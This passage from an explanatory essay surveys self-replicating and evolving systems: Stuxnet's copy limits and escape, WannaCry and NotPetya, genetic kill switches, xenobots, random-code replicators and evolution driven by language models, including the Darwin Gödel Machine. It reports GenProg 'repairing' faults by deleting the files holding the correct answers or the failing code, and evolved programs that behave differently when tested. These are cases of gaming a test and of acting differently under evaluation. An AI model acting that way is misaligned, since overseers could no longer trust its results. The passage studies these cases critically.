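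Stuxnet deleted itself from a removable drive once that drive had infected three computers, but it could spread to any number of drives. If every infected computer passed the worm to one new drive, and that drive infected three more computers, R would be 3 and the number of infected computers would grow quickly. The limit also had no effect on copies that spread over an office network.

An infected computer copied Stuxnet to removable drives only during the first 21 days after infection. This limit would reduce R where people rarely exchange drives. In a busy engineering firm, three weeks is probably enough time to infect several drives, and each newly infected computer apparently started its own 21-day period.

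Stuxnet spread only through local networks, removable drives and shared engineering files. Unlike the Morris worm, it could not search the internet for vulnerable computers. This probably slowed it, but it could still move between partner organisations that shared networks or files. Symantec traced 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones, at five organisations with a presence in Iran, and found about 1,800 network domains among the infected computers.

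Stuxnet's developers set the 2009 and 2010 versions to stop infecting computers on 24 June 2012. This expiry date was the best of the limits on copying because it applied to every copy without anyone having to find them, though it relied on each computer having the right date. It was also much too late to prevent an escape, since the worm had become public two years earlier. Nor does an expiry date stop developers from releasing a replacement. Stuxnet's developers had set an earlier version to stop infecting computers on 4 July 2009, and they compiled its successor twelve days before that.

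There are two accounts of how Stuxnet got out. In an interview with Michigan Public (2012), Sanger said that a programming error let it spread to an Iranian engineer's computer at Natanz, and that it began to spread around the world when the engineer later went online. The worm "did not detect that its environment had changed", he said. Symantec's records begin with the five organisations, and it attributes the wider spread to their contact with partners. Symantec did not name the five, so we can't tell from its data whether some copies also came out of Natanz. Its account fits better with the code it examined, which had no means of spreading across the open internet. In either case, Stuxnet's limits failed to keep it where its makers had put it.

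By 29 September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, about 60% of them in Iran. The number outside the intended target must be considerably higher than the roughly 40,000 in other countries, because many of the Iranian computers were probably nowhere near the plant. Symantec also missed any infected computer that could not contact the servers it was monitoring.

Outsiders probably did more to stop Stuxnet than its built-in limits did. VirusBlokAda, an antivirus company in Belarus, reported the worm on 17 June 2010, and other companies soon added it to their scanners. On 2 August, Microsoft fixed the flaw that Stuxnet used on removable drives, and on 14 September it fixed another in the Windows printing system. Reports of new infections in Iran stopped on 22 August, though Symantec thought that Iran had merely blocked the worm's outgoing messages. Symantec expected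 infections to fall as people repaired their computers but not to disappear, since such worms can persist for a long time on machines that nobody updates. The expiry date, nearly two years later, would have dealt with most of the remaining infections.

### WannaCry and NotPetya

An intelligence agency can also contribute to a worm without releasing one. Microsoft and many security researchers attribute EternalBlue, a method of breaking into Windows computers, to the US National Security Agency. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it.

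WannaCry, which appeared on 12 May, combined EternalBlue with software that encrypted a computer's files and demanded payment for restoring them. Europol, the European police agency, estimated that it had infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. British hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments. The US and British governments blamed North Korea. Estimates of the damage range from hundreds of millions of dollars to about $8 billion.

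Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, stopped most of the WannaCry outbreak by accident on its first day. The worm tried to contact an unregistered web address and shut itself down if it received a reply. Hutchins registered the address to track infections, which caused new copies to shut down. Within days, other people had released edited versions that used a different address or skipped the check.

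NotPetya followed on 27 June. It also used EternalBlue, along with other ways of spreading through a company's network, and it made files permanently unreadable. The attackers first distributed it through updates to an accounting program that many Ukrainian businesses used, but it soon reached multinational companies such as the shipping firm Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The US and British governments attributed it to the Russian military. Tom Bossert, a former White House homeland security adviser, confirmed to Wired that the government estimated the damage at more than $10 billion. Such totals are rough because most of the cost is lost business, which companies measure differently and don't always disclose.

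EternalBlue was a method of attack, not a worm. Other people built it into replicators of their own, so neither WannaCry nor NotPetya was an escaped military replicator. An expiry date and copy limits like Stuxnet's would not have helped, because anyone who can edit a program can leave them out.

### Why worms have not evolved by themselves

A successful worm seems to have much of what evolution needs. It has many copies, a finite supply of vulnerable computers, and opponents who delete some versions more effectively than others. But it lacks a supply of heritable changes that alter how well it copies itself or survives.

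By February 2011, Symantec had collected 3,280 unique samples of Stuxnet, but they represented only three variants, all made by Stuxnet's developers. The samples differed partly because Stuxnet added an entry to a log each time it infected a computer, and later copies inherited the whole log. This was a sort of heredity, but a longer log didn't help a copy reproduce, so selection could not act on these differences.

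Random copying errors are unlikely to supply better material. Stuxnet's main file on a removable drive was about 500 kilobytes long. If copying changed one byte in every 2,500, comparable to the lowest error rate Ray generally used in Tierra, each copy would contain about 200 changes. That is probably far too many for code that, unlike Tierra's, nobody designed to tolerate mutations. In practice, computers detect and correct almost all copying errors. Some software also carries a digital signature, which becomes invalid if a single byte changes. Stuxnet's drivers were signed with stolen certificates.

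Macro viruses of the 1990s are a partial exception. They were written in Microsoft Word's simple built-in programming language, and Word sometimes damaged them while copying them. Antivirus researcher Vesselin Bontchev documented damaged viruses that could still reproduce, in part because Word could skip a faulty line and carry on. Antivirus companies had to treat them as new variants. This is heritable variation in ordinary software, and it supports Ray's view that a forgiving language matters. But the variants had mostly lost or garbled parts of the original, and they did not accumulate new abilities.

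Malware that disguises itself can appear to evolve more than it does. A polymorphic virus encrypts most of its code with a different key each time it copies itself, so two copies may have few bytes in common even though they decrypt to the same program. Each copy gets a new disguise instead of inheriting its parent's, so even a very effective disguise isn't passed on. A good way to distinguish this variation from evolution is von Neumann's test of whether a change in the parent appears in its descendants.

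Metamorphic viruses come closer to evolving. They rewrite their own instructions into different ones with the same effect, and a copy may start from its parent's rewritten version. Some features of the altered code can then be inherited, and versions that scanners miss could become more common. That would be selection, but only on the code's appearance. The rewriting rules are supposed to preserve what the program does, so they don't give it a new way to enter a computer.

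New abilities in viruses and worms come from the people who write them. Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University who had also analysed the Morris worm, wrote that the number of known viruses grew to several thousand in the seven years after Brain, an early virus for personal computers, appeared in 1986. He sorted them into five "generations" of increasing sophistication, but warned that these did not necessarily follow one another in time. Brain already had some of the advanced features, which is easier to explain by differences in programmers' skill than by complex viruses descending from simple ones through small mutations. Spafford thought worms were rarer because writing one required an understanding of both networks and the target computers.

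Stuxnet shows how an author's changes can spread through an existing population. The March 2010 version had a new way of infecting computers from removable drives and accounted for 69% of the infections Symantec traced, although Symantec cautioned that its samples might not be representative. Copies on the same local network could also update one another, so an older copy could gain the new abilities without descending from the newer one.

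Malware does evolve if we count its authors as part of the system. People write variants, defenders remove the ones they recognise, and other people copy what worked, as they did with EternalBlue. But once its authors stop updating it, a worm gains no new abilities, and the number of computers it can infect shrinks as people patch or replace vulnerable machines.

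## DARPA's lifelike systems: from Physical Intelligence to xenobots

DARPA has several times asked researchers for systems, whether electronics, living cells or ordinary software, that would adapt more on their own than a worm does. Its documents mostly call for one or two of the four abilities, for practical purposes such as routing internet traffic or keeping cells ready for wounded soldiers, though reporters have tended to describe the programmes as attempts to create artificial life. In one DARPA-funded experiment, clusters of frog cells did make more clusters like themselves, but the copying stopped within four generations.

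### Physical Intelligence

DARPA posted a call for proposals named Physical Intelligence on 15 June 2009, according to the agency's *Current Solicitations*. In the call, quoted in The Register's *DARPA seeking Genesis-style godware capability* (2009), DARPA complained that research on intelligence and evolution often lacked any grounding in physics. It wanted "the first human-engineered open thermodynamic systems that spontaneously evolve" intelligent behaviour. An open thermodynamic system exchanges energy and matter with its surroundings, as a living cell or a candle flame does.

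Bidders could work with electronics or chemistry. The electronic version would consist of many simple units, which DARPA compared to gates, cells or neurons, perhaps in a simulated world about as complicated as Tetris. The units would arrange themselves into something like an internet router that kept reorganising itself. Researchers would then extract the algorithm and run it on a conventional computer. In the chemical version, a mixture would form a drug, a fuel cell or something similarly complex without human intervention.

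The Register's writer concluded, "reading between the lines", that DARPA wanted intelligent life that might outclass humanity. This goes well beyond the passages he quotes. DARPA wanted systems that change and improve, and selection might have been one way to get them, but in those passages it does not ask for anything that copies itself. In physics, to "evolve" often just means to change over time. A router could rearrange its connections for years without copying itself, much as a brain learns without reproducing. Nor did DARPA ask for systems that persist on their own, since researchers would supply the energy and make any copies of the algorithm.

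James Gimzewski and Adam Stieg's group at the University of California, Los Angeles, credited the programme with supporting its atomic switch networks, an unusual type of hardware made of tangled silver wires. The wires grow chemically, and their junctions conduct better or worse depending on earlier signals. The networks partly organise themselves but do not replicate.

### BioDesign

In February 2010 DARPA requested $6.0 million to start BioDesign, about 4% of a $137 million project on biological materials and devices (*Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification*, 2010). BioDesign aimed to design biological functions the way engineers design machines, to eliminate "the randomness of natural evolutionary advancement".

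The press took most interest in a plan for something that could "live indefinitely". Popular Science's *DARPA Wants to Override Evolution to Make Immortal Synthetic Organisms* (2010) described creatures that would live forever and presumably obey their human masters, and the magazine's *What Could Possibly Go Wrong* (2011) again applied the phrase to organisms. DARPA's budget applies it to "regenerative cells" that would live indefinitely "until needed for an injury repair or therapeutic application", which is closer to a very long shelf life than to an immortal creature. Nextgov's *DARPA's Mad Science?* (2010) was more careful than most and printed the budget's wording next to the alarming version.

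DARPA wanted the "self-destruct" option in case of the "nefarious removal" of an organism, meaning theft, though Popular Science presented it as a precaution against creatures going haywire. The other safeguards also dealt with human misuse. Genetic locks would make DNA "tamper proof" and protect commercial applications, and a permanent addition to an organism's genome would record its use and history, like the serial number on a handgun.

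BioDesign therefore sought cells that would persist while people stored and looked after them. It did not seek selection, and DARPA's stated aim was to eliminate the randomness that selection works on. The program needed very faithful heredity, because a serial number is useless if it changes as the organism reproduces.

Biologists objected to the premise. David Fitch of New York University told Wired that evolution by selection isn't random, and that engineers already use it as an efficient method of design. He was right about selection, but mutations are random with respect to what an organism needs, which may be what DARPA meant. A more serious difficulty is that designing an organism's first genome does not stop later copies from mutating, so an organism that reproduces will start to evolve again as soon as it leaves the lab. This also makes a self-destruct option hard to rely on.

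The budget request shows what DARPA intended to do in 2011, but I would not infer from it that anyone made such cells.

### Why genetic kill switches fail

A genetic kill switch is a set of genes that kills a cell when a chosen signal appears or disappears. Like von Neumann's extra device F, it plays no part in reproduction, so a mutation that breaks the switch does not stop the cell from dividing, and the cell's descendants inherit the broken switch.

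Suppose that one division in a million breaks the kill switch. Growing a billion bacteria from a single cell takes about a billion divisions, so about 1,000 of them will produce a cell with a broken switch. The total number of such cells will be higher, because early mutants pass the defect to their descendants. Triggering the switch kills almost all the bacteria, but even 1,000 survivors can restore the population in 20 doublings. *E. coli* can do that in less than seven hours under ideal conditions, and the switch will not work on the new population.

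The mutants may start to take over even before anyone triggers the switch. Many switches produce a toxin, and if they make a little of it while off, cells with a broken switch grow faster than the rest. A second, independent switch helps a great deal because a cell has to lose both. However, a single mutation can sometimes disable two switches that share a component.

Under the usual safety standard, set by US National Institutes of Health guidelines, fewer than one cell in 100 million should escape. Finn Stirling, Pamela Silver and colleagues at Harvard reported one of the better results in 2017. Their switch killed *E. coli* in the cold, so that bacteria leaving a warm body would die. They screened versions of the switch for stability, and it still worked after 140 generations in the laboratory. After ten days in the guts of mice, fewer than one bacterium in 100,000 escaped it. That is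 impressive for a kill switch, but it is only an upper limit, and it is a thousand times looser than the standard.

Making the organism depend on something it cannot find outside the laboratory seems to work better than a kill switch. In 2015 Alexis Rovner, Farren Isaacs and colleagues at Yale altered *E. coli* so that its essential proteins required a synthetic amino acid. Among about 100 billion cells, they found none that could grow without it. A cell can easily escape a kill switch by losing a function, but these bacteria would have had to gain one or undo several changes at once.

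If a software replicator varied and evolved, a copy that lost its expiry date would outlast the others. Stuxnet's expiry date did not have this weakness because its copies were all meant to be identical.

### BRASS

DARPA (2015) announced a four-year project, Building Resource Adaptive Software Systems (BRASS), to find out what software and data would need to stay useful for "in excess of 100 years". It addressed the fairly mundane problem that a program relies on other people's libraries, devices and communication protocols, and may stop working when one of them changes. Military & Aerospace Electronics (2015) blamed the short life of military software on problems such as poorly documented interfaces between programs and improvised data formats.

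DARPA's *Building Resource Adaptive Software Systems* proposes better programming tools that would work out which resources a program needs, change the program when those resources change, and check that the new version works. For instance, if an update removed the software that a navigation program used to find its position, the tools might substitute another source of position data and confirm that the result was accurate enough.

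Two news articles gave a rather different impression of BRASS. Motherboard's *DARPA Wants to Make a Computer Program that Evolves for 100 Years* opened with fears of AI enslaving people, and SiliconANGLE's *DARPA announces project to build evolving software that never dies* (2015) presented the software as immortal. BRASS sought persistence only for software that its owners wanted to keep. Making software survive an update is a different problem from making it survive an administrator who is trying to delete it. DARPA's description of the goal does not involve programs copying themselves or variants competing.

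The University of Birmingham lists its project *DARPA-BAA-15-36 Building Resource Adaptive Software Systems (BRASS)* as having run from November 2015 to November 2019 with funding from the company Charles River Analytics. A team at Carnegie Mellon University worked on mobile robots that could change their plans and settings when a sensor failed or the battery ran low. These results are useful, but four years was too short to test BRASS's hundred-year goal.

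### Software repaired by evolution

DARPA also helped fund research in which ordinary software actually evolved. Stephanie Forrest, then at the University of New Mexico, and Westley Weimer, then at the University of Virginia, led the development of GenProg, the repair system that once achieved a perfect score by deleting the files that held the correct answers. Its other funders included the US National Science Foundation and the Air Force.

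GenProg starts with a faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which the program fails. It makes many variants by deleting statements, or by copying and moving statements from elsewhere in the same program. It then tests the variants, keeps the best, combines and mutates them, and repeats until one passes every test or time runs out. The process involves heredity and selection but, as in other genetic algorithms, the programs do not copy themselves.

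In 2012 the team reported that GenProg had repaired 55 of 105 faults in widely used programs, at a cost of about $8 each. Three years later, Zichao Qi, Martin Rinard and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology re-examined the repairs and judged that GenProg had correctly repaired only two of the 55 faults. Most of the repairs amounted to deleting the part of the program that misbehaved. Some didn't even pass the original tests, which the GenProg team had missed because of mistakes in how it ran them. As in Ofria's test environment, evolution had produced programs that scored well, but the scoring was a poor measure of what the programmers wanted.

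A related finding matters more for artificial life. Forrest, Weimer and their colleagues made random changes to 22 programs and found that more than 30% of the changes had no effect on the test results. Ray had thought real machine languages were too brittle for this. So many changes passed the tests partly because the researchers deleted, copied or swapped whole statements or instructions, which usually leaves valid code, instead of altering single bits. Some of the "harmless" changes probably did damage that the tests missed. Even so, the result suggests that ordinary software can tolerate a good deal of variation if it comes from something other than raw copying errors. A worm would have to carry the code for making such changes, and most of the changes that survived would not help it.

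### How xenobots make more xenobots

Xenobots are small clusters of living frog cells that can move around in a dish. Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues reported in *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms* (2021) that these clusters can also make more xenobots. "Kinematic" means they do this by moving rather than by growing and dividing.

The researchers took stem cells from day-old embryos of the frog *Xenopus laevis*. In a weak salt solution, the cells stuck together in balls of about 3,000 and grew cilia, tiny beating hairs that let the balls swim. A ball normally lives for 10 to 14 days, until its cells use up the energy stored from the egg.

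To start a round of replication, the researchers put 12 balls in a dish with about 60,000 loose stem cells. As the balls swam, they happened to push some of the loose cells into piles. The cells in a pile stuck together, and a pile of at least 50 could develop over five days into a new swimming ball. The researchers then moved the offspring to a clean dish with fresh loose cells. When they left loose cells in a dish without balls, no offspring formed, so the adults were causing the offspring to form, which is enough to meet the broad definition of a replicator.

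Replication soon stopped. In four of five trials, the balls produced one generation of offspring, and in the fifth they produced two. Each generation was smaller and less numerous than the last, until the offspring were too small to swim. Tripling the density of loose cells did not make the offspring of ordinary balls appreciably larger.

Kriegman and colleagues then used a computer to look for a better shape. Their program generated 16 random shapes, simulated a group of nine xenobots with each shape, and scored the shape by how many generations the group produced. It copied and mutated the shapes that did well, discarded worse ones, and repeated the process for 48 hours. They ran 49 such searches. The best design they could build was a thick letter C, whose narrow mouth collected loose cells and pushed them along. Douglas Blackiston made the C-shaped xenobots by hand, flattening balls of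 cells and then carving them with forceps and a fine hot wire.

| Shape of the first xenobots | Trials | Generations of offspring |
|---|---|---|
| Ball | 5 | 1, 1, 1, 1 and 2 |
| C shape | 3 | 2, 3 and 4 |

The C shape averaged three generations across only three trials. A fungal infection ended the two-generation trial early, so the design may be a little better than that average suggests. Wyss Institute's *AI-designed Xenobots reveal entirely new form of biological self-replication* quotes Kriegman describing a line of descent that ran to great-great-grandchildren, which happened in only one of the trials.

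### What a xenobot inherits

The C shape produced larger offspring than the ball did, but the offspring were balls. The improved design lasted for one generation, and later generations benefited only because their parents were larger. Across the eight trials, the size of the first offspring was closely correlated with the number of generations that followed. The advantage was temporary and shrank each time the xenobots replicated.

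Adult xenobots produce offspring by pushing together loose cells that came from other embryos. None of the adults' DNA goes into the offspring, so a mutation in an adult's cells would not be inherited. The offspring resemble their parents because frog stem cells tend to form swimming balls under these conditions.

The C shape fails von Neumann's test for heredity at the first step. Kriegman and colleagues say they can find no clear counterpart in a xenobot to von Neumann's constructor, copier, controller or description. In his terms, xenobots are closer to a growing crystal than to his self-reproducing machine, although, unlike crystals, they can swim to their raw material.

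The experiment's heredity and selection took place only inside the computer, where simulated shapes mutated and competed. A person then carved the winning shape out of living tissue, which replicated to a limited extent in the dish. The shape could not pass from one xenobot to the next unless a person carved it again.

### Why xenobots stop

Xenobots do not feed or grow, so researchers must supply the cells for every new one. The 60,000 loose cells in a dish contain about as much material as 20 adult xenobots. If the researchers withhold these cells, replication ends with the current generation, which dies within about two weeks. Even with a full dish, later generations soon become too small to replicate. The experiment therefore did not show that a xenobot population could keep its reproduction number at 1 or above, even when supplied with cells.

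Kriegman and colleagues are optimistic about what would happen without these limits. In their simulation, replicating xenobots accidentally pushed wires into place and completed electrical circuits, and after each round the researchers divided the offspring between two new dishes. After 50 rounds, the xenobots had switched on 5,024 lights. A robot arm that switched on four lights per round would have switched on 200. The section is titled "Exponential Utility", but the number of lights grew roughly with the square of time, which is much slower than exponential growth. The forecast also assumes a growing supply of circuit parts and loose cells. The researchers point out that a female frog can produce thousands of eggs a day and that frogs reproduce, but then the xenobots' population growth would depend on the frogs' reproduction.

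Joshua Bongard, who co-wrote the paper, argued when it appeared that the xenobots were safe because they lived only in a laboratory, were easy to extinguish and had gone through ethical review. He said he was more worried about pandemics and climate change. His argument is strong for these clusters. They depend on people to supply loose cells, the right temperature and a clean dish, and a mutation is unlikely to let them survive without that help in the way it can let bacteria survive a kill switch. They also have no way to accumulate mutations from one generation to the next.

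Simon Coghlan and Kobi Leins, two Australian scholars of the ethics and law of new technologies, replied in The Conversation, asking whether such research could lead to new bioweapons as well as to "grey goo", the old fear that tiny replicators might consume everything around them. The safety case deals well with grey goo. It is weaker on weapons, because even if one laboratory can easily stop its own xenobots, others might use the same methods to build something more dangerous. I can't see an obvious way to make a weapon from something that dies in two weeks and needs frog embryos to reproduce, but later designs might not have those limits.

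One prominent line of later work moved away from replication. In 2023 Gizem Gumuskaya, Michael Levin and colleagues made "anthrobots" from human airway cells. These can move, and groups of them helped cultured nerve cells grow across a gap, but anthrobots do not replicate.

### Whether DARPA ever asked for artificial life

DARPA's grant for the xenobot paper came from Lifelong Learning Machines, a programme about AI systems that keep learning after their initial training. DARPA thus paid for a form of self-replication that was not the programme's goal, just as it helped pay for one of the Avida studies under a programme about the laws of biology.

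Its other programmes on lifelike systems also stop short of combining replication with evolution:

- Programmable Matter, which appears in DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2010), sought small particles that would assemble into useful objects on command and come apart again. The particles would not make more particles.
- The same budget records an exploration of evolutionary computing for tasks such as guiding vehicles, which is evolution as an engineering tool.
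- Living Foundries, for which DARPA (2011) invited proposals, aimed to turn biology into an engineering practice and speed up the cycle of designing, building and testing. Engineered microbes do copy themselves, but the designer is supposed to choose the changes.
- DARPA's *Biological Control* sought controllers made of biological parts that could steer living systems, from single molecules up to whole populations of organisms. This is closer to containment than to artificial life.
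- DARPA's *Rethinking robotics* (2026) asks for ideas about robot materials that can sense, adapt and act without constant outside computation. It concerns how a single robot responds to its surroundings.

Physical Intelligence came closest to a request for self-replicating artificial life, because DARPA explicitly asked for systems that evolve, though not for ones that copy themselves. No publicly known defence programme has asked for both in software. The public record is weaker evidence about secret work, since Stuxnet did not appear in any published list of solicitations and a classified programme to build an evolving replicator presumably wouldn't either.

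## Replicators from random code, and programs varied by language models

People wrote Tierra's first program, the worms that spread on real networks, and nearly all the useful changes to those worms. Two recent lines of research explore other sources of replicators and useful changes. In one, researchers start with random code and wait for a replicator to appear. In the other, they use a language model to propose changes to a working program, because its changes leave the program working more often than random ones do.

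Using language models to vary programs matters more to anyone who wants a replicator outside the laboratory. Programmers have known how to write self-copying programs for more than 50 years, but nobody had a good way to make such a program vary usefully by itself.

### Replicators without an ancestor

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Jyrki Alakuijala and colleagues, most of them at Google, reported the best-known experiment with random code in *Computational Life* (2024). John Koza had earlier noticed that a random search through programs in the language Lisp could turn up self-replicating ones, according to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025). The Google team wanted to know what would happen if random programs kept interacting with each other.

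Their main experiment used a pool of programs, each a string of 64 random bytes, in a very small language called BFF. Most byte values mean nothing in BFF and the simulator skips them, so a random program consists largely of blanks. The simulator then repeats four steps:

1. It picks two programs at random.
2. It joins them end to end, making one program of 128 bytes.
3. It runs the joined program, with a limit on the number of steps in case of an endless loop. The instructions can read and write anywhere in the 128 bytes, so each half can change itself or the other.
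4. It cuts the result in the middle and returns both halves to the pool.

In the standard version, the simulator also occasionally changes a byte at random. It does not score the programs and has no routine for copying them. A program spreads only if, when run, it overwrites its partner with a copy of itself.

The team detected takeovers by compressing the contents of the pool, because near-identical programs compress far more than random bytes do. In 40% of 1,000 runs, a takeover occurred within 16,000 epochs. An epoch is a round in which each program is paired about once.

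Replicators also took over in runs without the random byte changes, because programs produce plenty of new code by overwriting parts of themselves and each other. Replicators took over in other languages too, including Forth and the machine code of the Z80, a processor from the 1970s.

No replicator arose in the team's experiments with SUBLEQ, a language whose single instruction subtracts one number from another and then jumps if the result is not positive. Replicators are possible in SUBLEQ, but their length probably kept them from arising. Each extra byte that must have one particular value makes a working program 256 times rarer in random code, so a replicator only a few bytes longer can be too rare to appear.

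### How much the simulator does

Compression misses any replicator that dies out before it spreads. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, a follow-up from the same Google group, tested for replication directly. They put a program next to random bytes and ran the pair. They then moved the contents of the second half to the front, put fresh random bytes behind them and ran the pair again. They did this five times in all, in nine separate chains. A program counted as a replicator if at least 48 of its 64 bytes were preserved reliably. This is close to von Neumann's test for heredity, because copies of copies must still work.

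The test let them check whether programs need to run into each other for the first replicator to appear. They compared the pool with programs generated from scratch:

| Source of the programs | Programs tested per replicator found |
|---|---|
| The pool, running in pairs | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, about half of them instructions | 450,000 |
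| The same, with the value 64 treated as an instruction | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because the two programs in a pair start 64 bytes apart, so it makes a copy more likely to land in the right place. Knierim and colleagues say that the last method is about 25 times as efficient as the pool, but their own counts give a factor of 53. (They seem to have divided by pairings, each of which produces two programs to test.)

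Generating a whole new program changes far more bytes than a pairing does, so they also tried changing only one byte in 200 at each step. With the best choice of bytes, this took 1.9 million programs, still fewer than the pool took.

The takeover, however, required programs to interact, because a replicator that appears in a list of independent random programs has nothing to overwrite. The team also limited how far the pool could combine copied pieces, and replicators still appeared but did not take over.

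The chance that a random program in BFF is a replicator, one in 29 million, is about the same as the chance of guessing three particular bytes correctly. Replicators are this common because a copying routine can be as short as four bytes, whereas the shortest program that evolved in Tierra had 22 instructions. The simulator handles the other steps of replication. It brings the programs together, starts the run in the right place and cuts the result where the copy begins. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* argues, in von Neumann's terms, that such replicators mostly copy a description while the host system does the construction. An ordinary computer does none of this for a file of random bytes, so the odds of a replicator appearing there by accident would be far lower.

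### Whether complexity kept rising

*Computational Life* reports that increasingly complex behaviour continued to emerge after the replicators took over. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) tested how far this could go by giving the programs a task. They divided 524,288 random Z80 programs of 32 bytes each into 32 groups and assigned each group a polynomial to calculate. A program that failed had a 30% chance of interacting with another program in that round, while one that succeeded had a 100% chance, minus a deduction for long running times. A successful program still had to copy itself to spread.

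Within a million epochs, the same programs evolved the ability to copy themselves and to solve arithmetic tasks. The first successful replicators were long chains of instructions that copied two bytes at a time and filled all 32 bytes of the program. They had no room for arithmetic, so the number of solved tasks fell as they spread. Later replicators used a single Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory, which left most of the program free. When the researchers removed that instruction and similar ones, programs evolved a loop that copied one byte at a time.

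This seems to contradict Ray's view that real machine code is too brittle to evolve, but the experimenters had made the environment very forgiving. Any write outside the pair's 64 bytes wrapped around to land back inside them, so a stray write could not crash anything else. The Z80's "push" instruction, one of its simplest, writes to a location held in the processor. At the start of each run this location was the far end of the partner's code, so "push" wrote straight into the partner.

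In a minority of runs, programs also evolved to behave differently when the researchers tested them, as Ofria's digital organisms had. One part of the processor held the input number during a test, which was usually not zero, but always held zero during an interaction. These programs stopped early only when the number was not zero, which avoided the deduction for long running times. This did no harm, but it shows that a program only 32 bytes long can respond to being tested.

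The set-up limited how complex the programs became. Completely isolated groups solved nothing harder than first-degree polynomials. When 5% of pairings drew a partner from the whole population, solutions to easy tasks helped other groups solve harder ones, much as the simpler logic functions had helped in Avida. With 64 groups, some programs could calculate sixth-degree polynomials. Cicala and colleagues think programs got no further because they were limited to 32 bytes and had no way to cooperate. Programs solved more of the harder tasks in a version where the simulator copied them, so having to copy themselves was a handicap.

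The plateau seen in Tierra and Avida therefore remains unsolved. The researchers supplied every task. Google employs nearly everyone on the two 2026 teams and presumably paid for the computing.

### Language models as a source of variation

Language models can do some of the work of a worm's author. They have learned from a great deal of existing code, so the changes they propose are often valid and sometimes useful. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces this approach to *Evolution through Large Models*, a 2023 paper by Joel Lehman and others. Otherwise, the process is much like an ordinary genetic algorithm.

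### Digital Red Queen

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to evolve programs for Core War, a 1984 game. The programs, called warriors, take turns running in a shared memory of 8,000 cells, and the last one running wins. A warrior can stop an opponent by overwriting its code with an instruction that ends it. Some warriors scatter these instructions everywhere, some search for the opponent first, and some copy themselves around the memory, which makes it hard to destroy every copy.

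The method starts with one warrior and, in each round, evolves a new one to beat all the earlier champions together. The software picks a stored program at random, GPT-4.1 mini (a small OpenAI model) writes a modified version, and the simulator scores it in battles. The software sorts programs into categories by how many processes they start and how much memory they use. A new program can replace only a worse one in its own category, which keeps some variety in the population. Without the categories, the warriors did noticeably worse.

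Evolution made a large difference even against fixed opponents. A warrior that the model wrote in one attempt beat an average of 1.7% of 294 human-written warriors. The researchers then ran 1,000 steps of evolution against each human warrior separately, and 89.1% of the human warriors lost to at least one evolved warrior. But the evolved warriors were specialists, and on average each could beat or tie with only 27.9% of the human warriors.

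Warriors evolved against a growing list of champions did better against opponents they had not faced before. One beat or tied with about 85% of the human-written warriors, but the researchers chose it as an example of a strong performer, so it is not typical.

Even so, this arms race slowed down. Over successive rounds, each new champion differed less from the last, and warriors from 96 separate runs came to fight in more similar ways, though their code stayed different. Part of the slowdown comes from the setup, because adding a tenth opponent to the list changes the challenge less than adding a second. The trend towards a single style was weak, and the researchers estimated that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

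Some of the warriors are replicators in the full sense because they copy themselves during a battle. But those copies disappear when the battle ends, and the evolutionary software copies the warriors that go on to the next round. The researchers defined the score, and GPT-4.1 mini stayed the same throughout. Using larger models made no significant difference in early tests.

The paper doesn't report the total computation used, but the experiment against fixed opponents alone took 294,000 steps of evolution. Kumar and colleagues, who work at MIT and the company Sakana AI, were funded in part by a US Office of Naval Research grant, a National Science Foundation fellowship and a Packard fellowship. Defence money therefore helped pay for programs that evolve by fighting one another. The stated purpose of the work is to study the contest between attackers and defenders in a safe setting, and the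 researchers suggest using the method to test systems for weaknesses before deployment.

Kumar and colleagues say a warrior cannot run outside the simulator, which protects other computers as Tierra's simulator did. The team still had to add code to the simulator to handle the enormous numbers that some of the model's programs produced.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test. Jeff Clune worked on both this paper and the earlier DARPA-supported Avida study.

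Their system evolves a coding agent, an AI agent that writes and repairs software. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each cycle, the system picks a parent from an archive, and a separate language model reads a record of the parent's failures and suggests an improvement. The parent then makes that change to its own code, producing a new agent. If the new agent can still edit code, it goes into the archive and attempts more tasks.

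The system picks parents at random, with each agent's chance proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where a is the share of tasks it solves and n is the number of working offspring it already has. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no offspring is about ten times as likely to become a parent as a childless agent that solves a fifth of them. After nine working offspring, its advantage is gone. This is a sensible way to search, but it is nearly the reverse of natural selection, in which leaving more offspring is what success consists of. Nor does the system ever delete an agent from the archive, so agents do not compete for space.

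The researchers produced 80 new agents in each run and compared the full system with versions that each lacked one feature. SWE-bench consists of real bugs in public software projects, and Polyglot consists of programming exercises in several languages.

| Version | Best score on SWE-bench | Best score on Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
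| Starting agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Keeping old agents mattered most, because a system that kept only the latest agent had trouble recovering when a new agent scored worse than its parent. Such drops occurred twice in the line of descent that led to the best SWE-bench agent, and they also occurred in the line that led to EQU in Avida.

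The table somewhat overstates the gains because its Polyglot scores come from the 50 tasks used during evolution. On the full set, the best agent solved 30.7%. The researchers also gave the evolved agents different language models. On SWE-bench, the best agent raised the score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model it had not evolved with, from 19.0% to 59.5%. On Polyglot, it improved the scores of two Claude models by little more than one percentage point each, so some of the changes were probably useful only with the model used during evolution.

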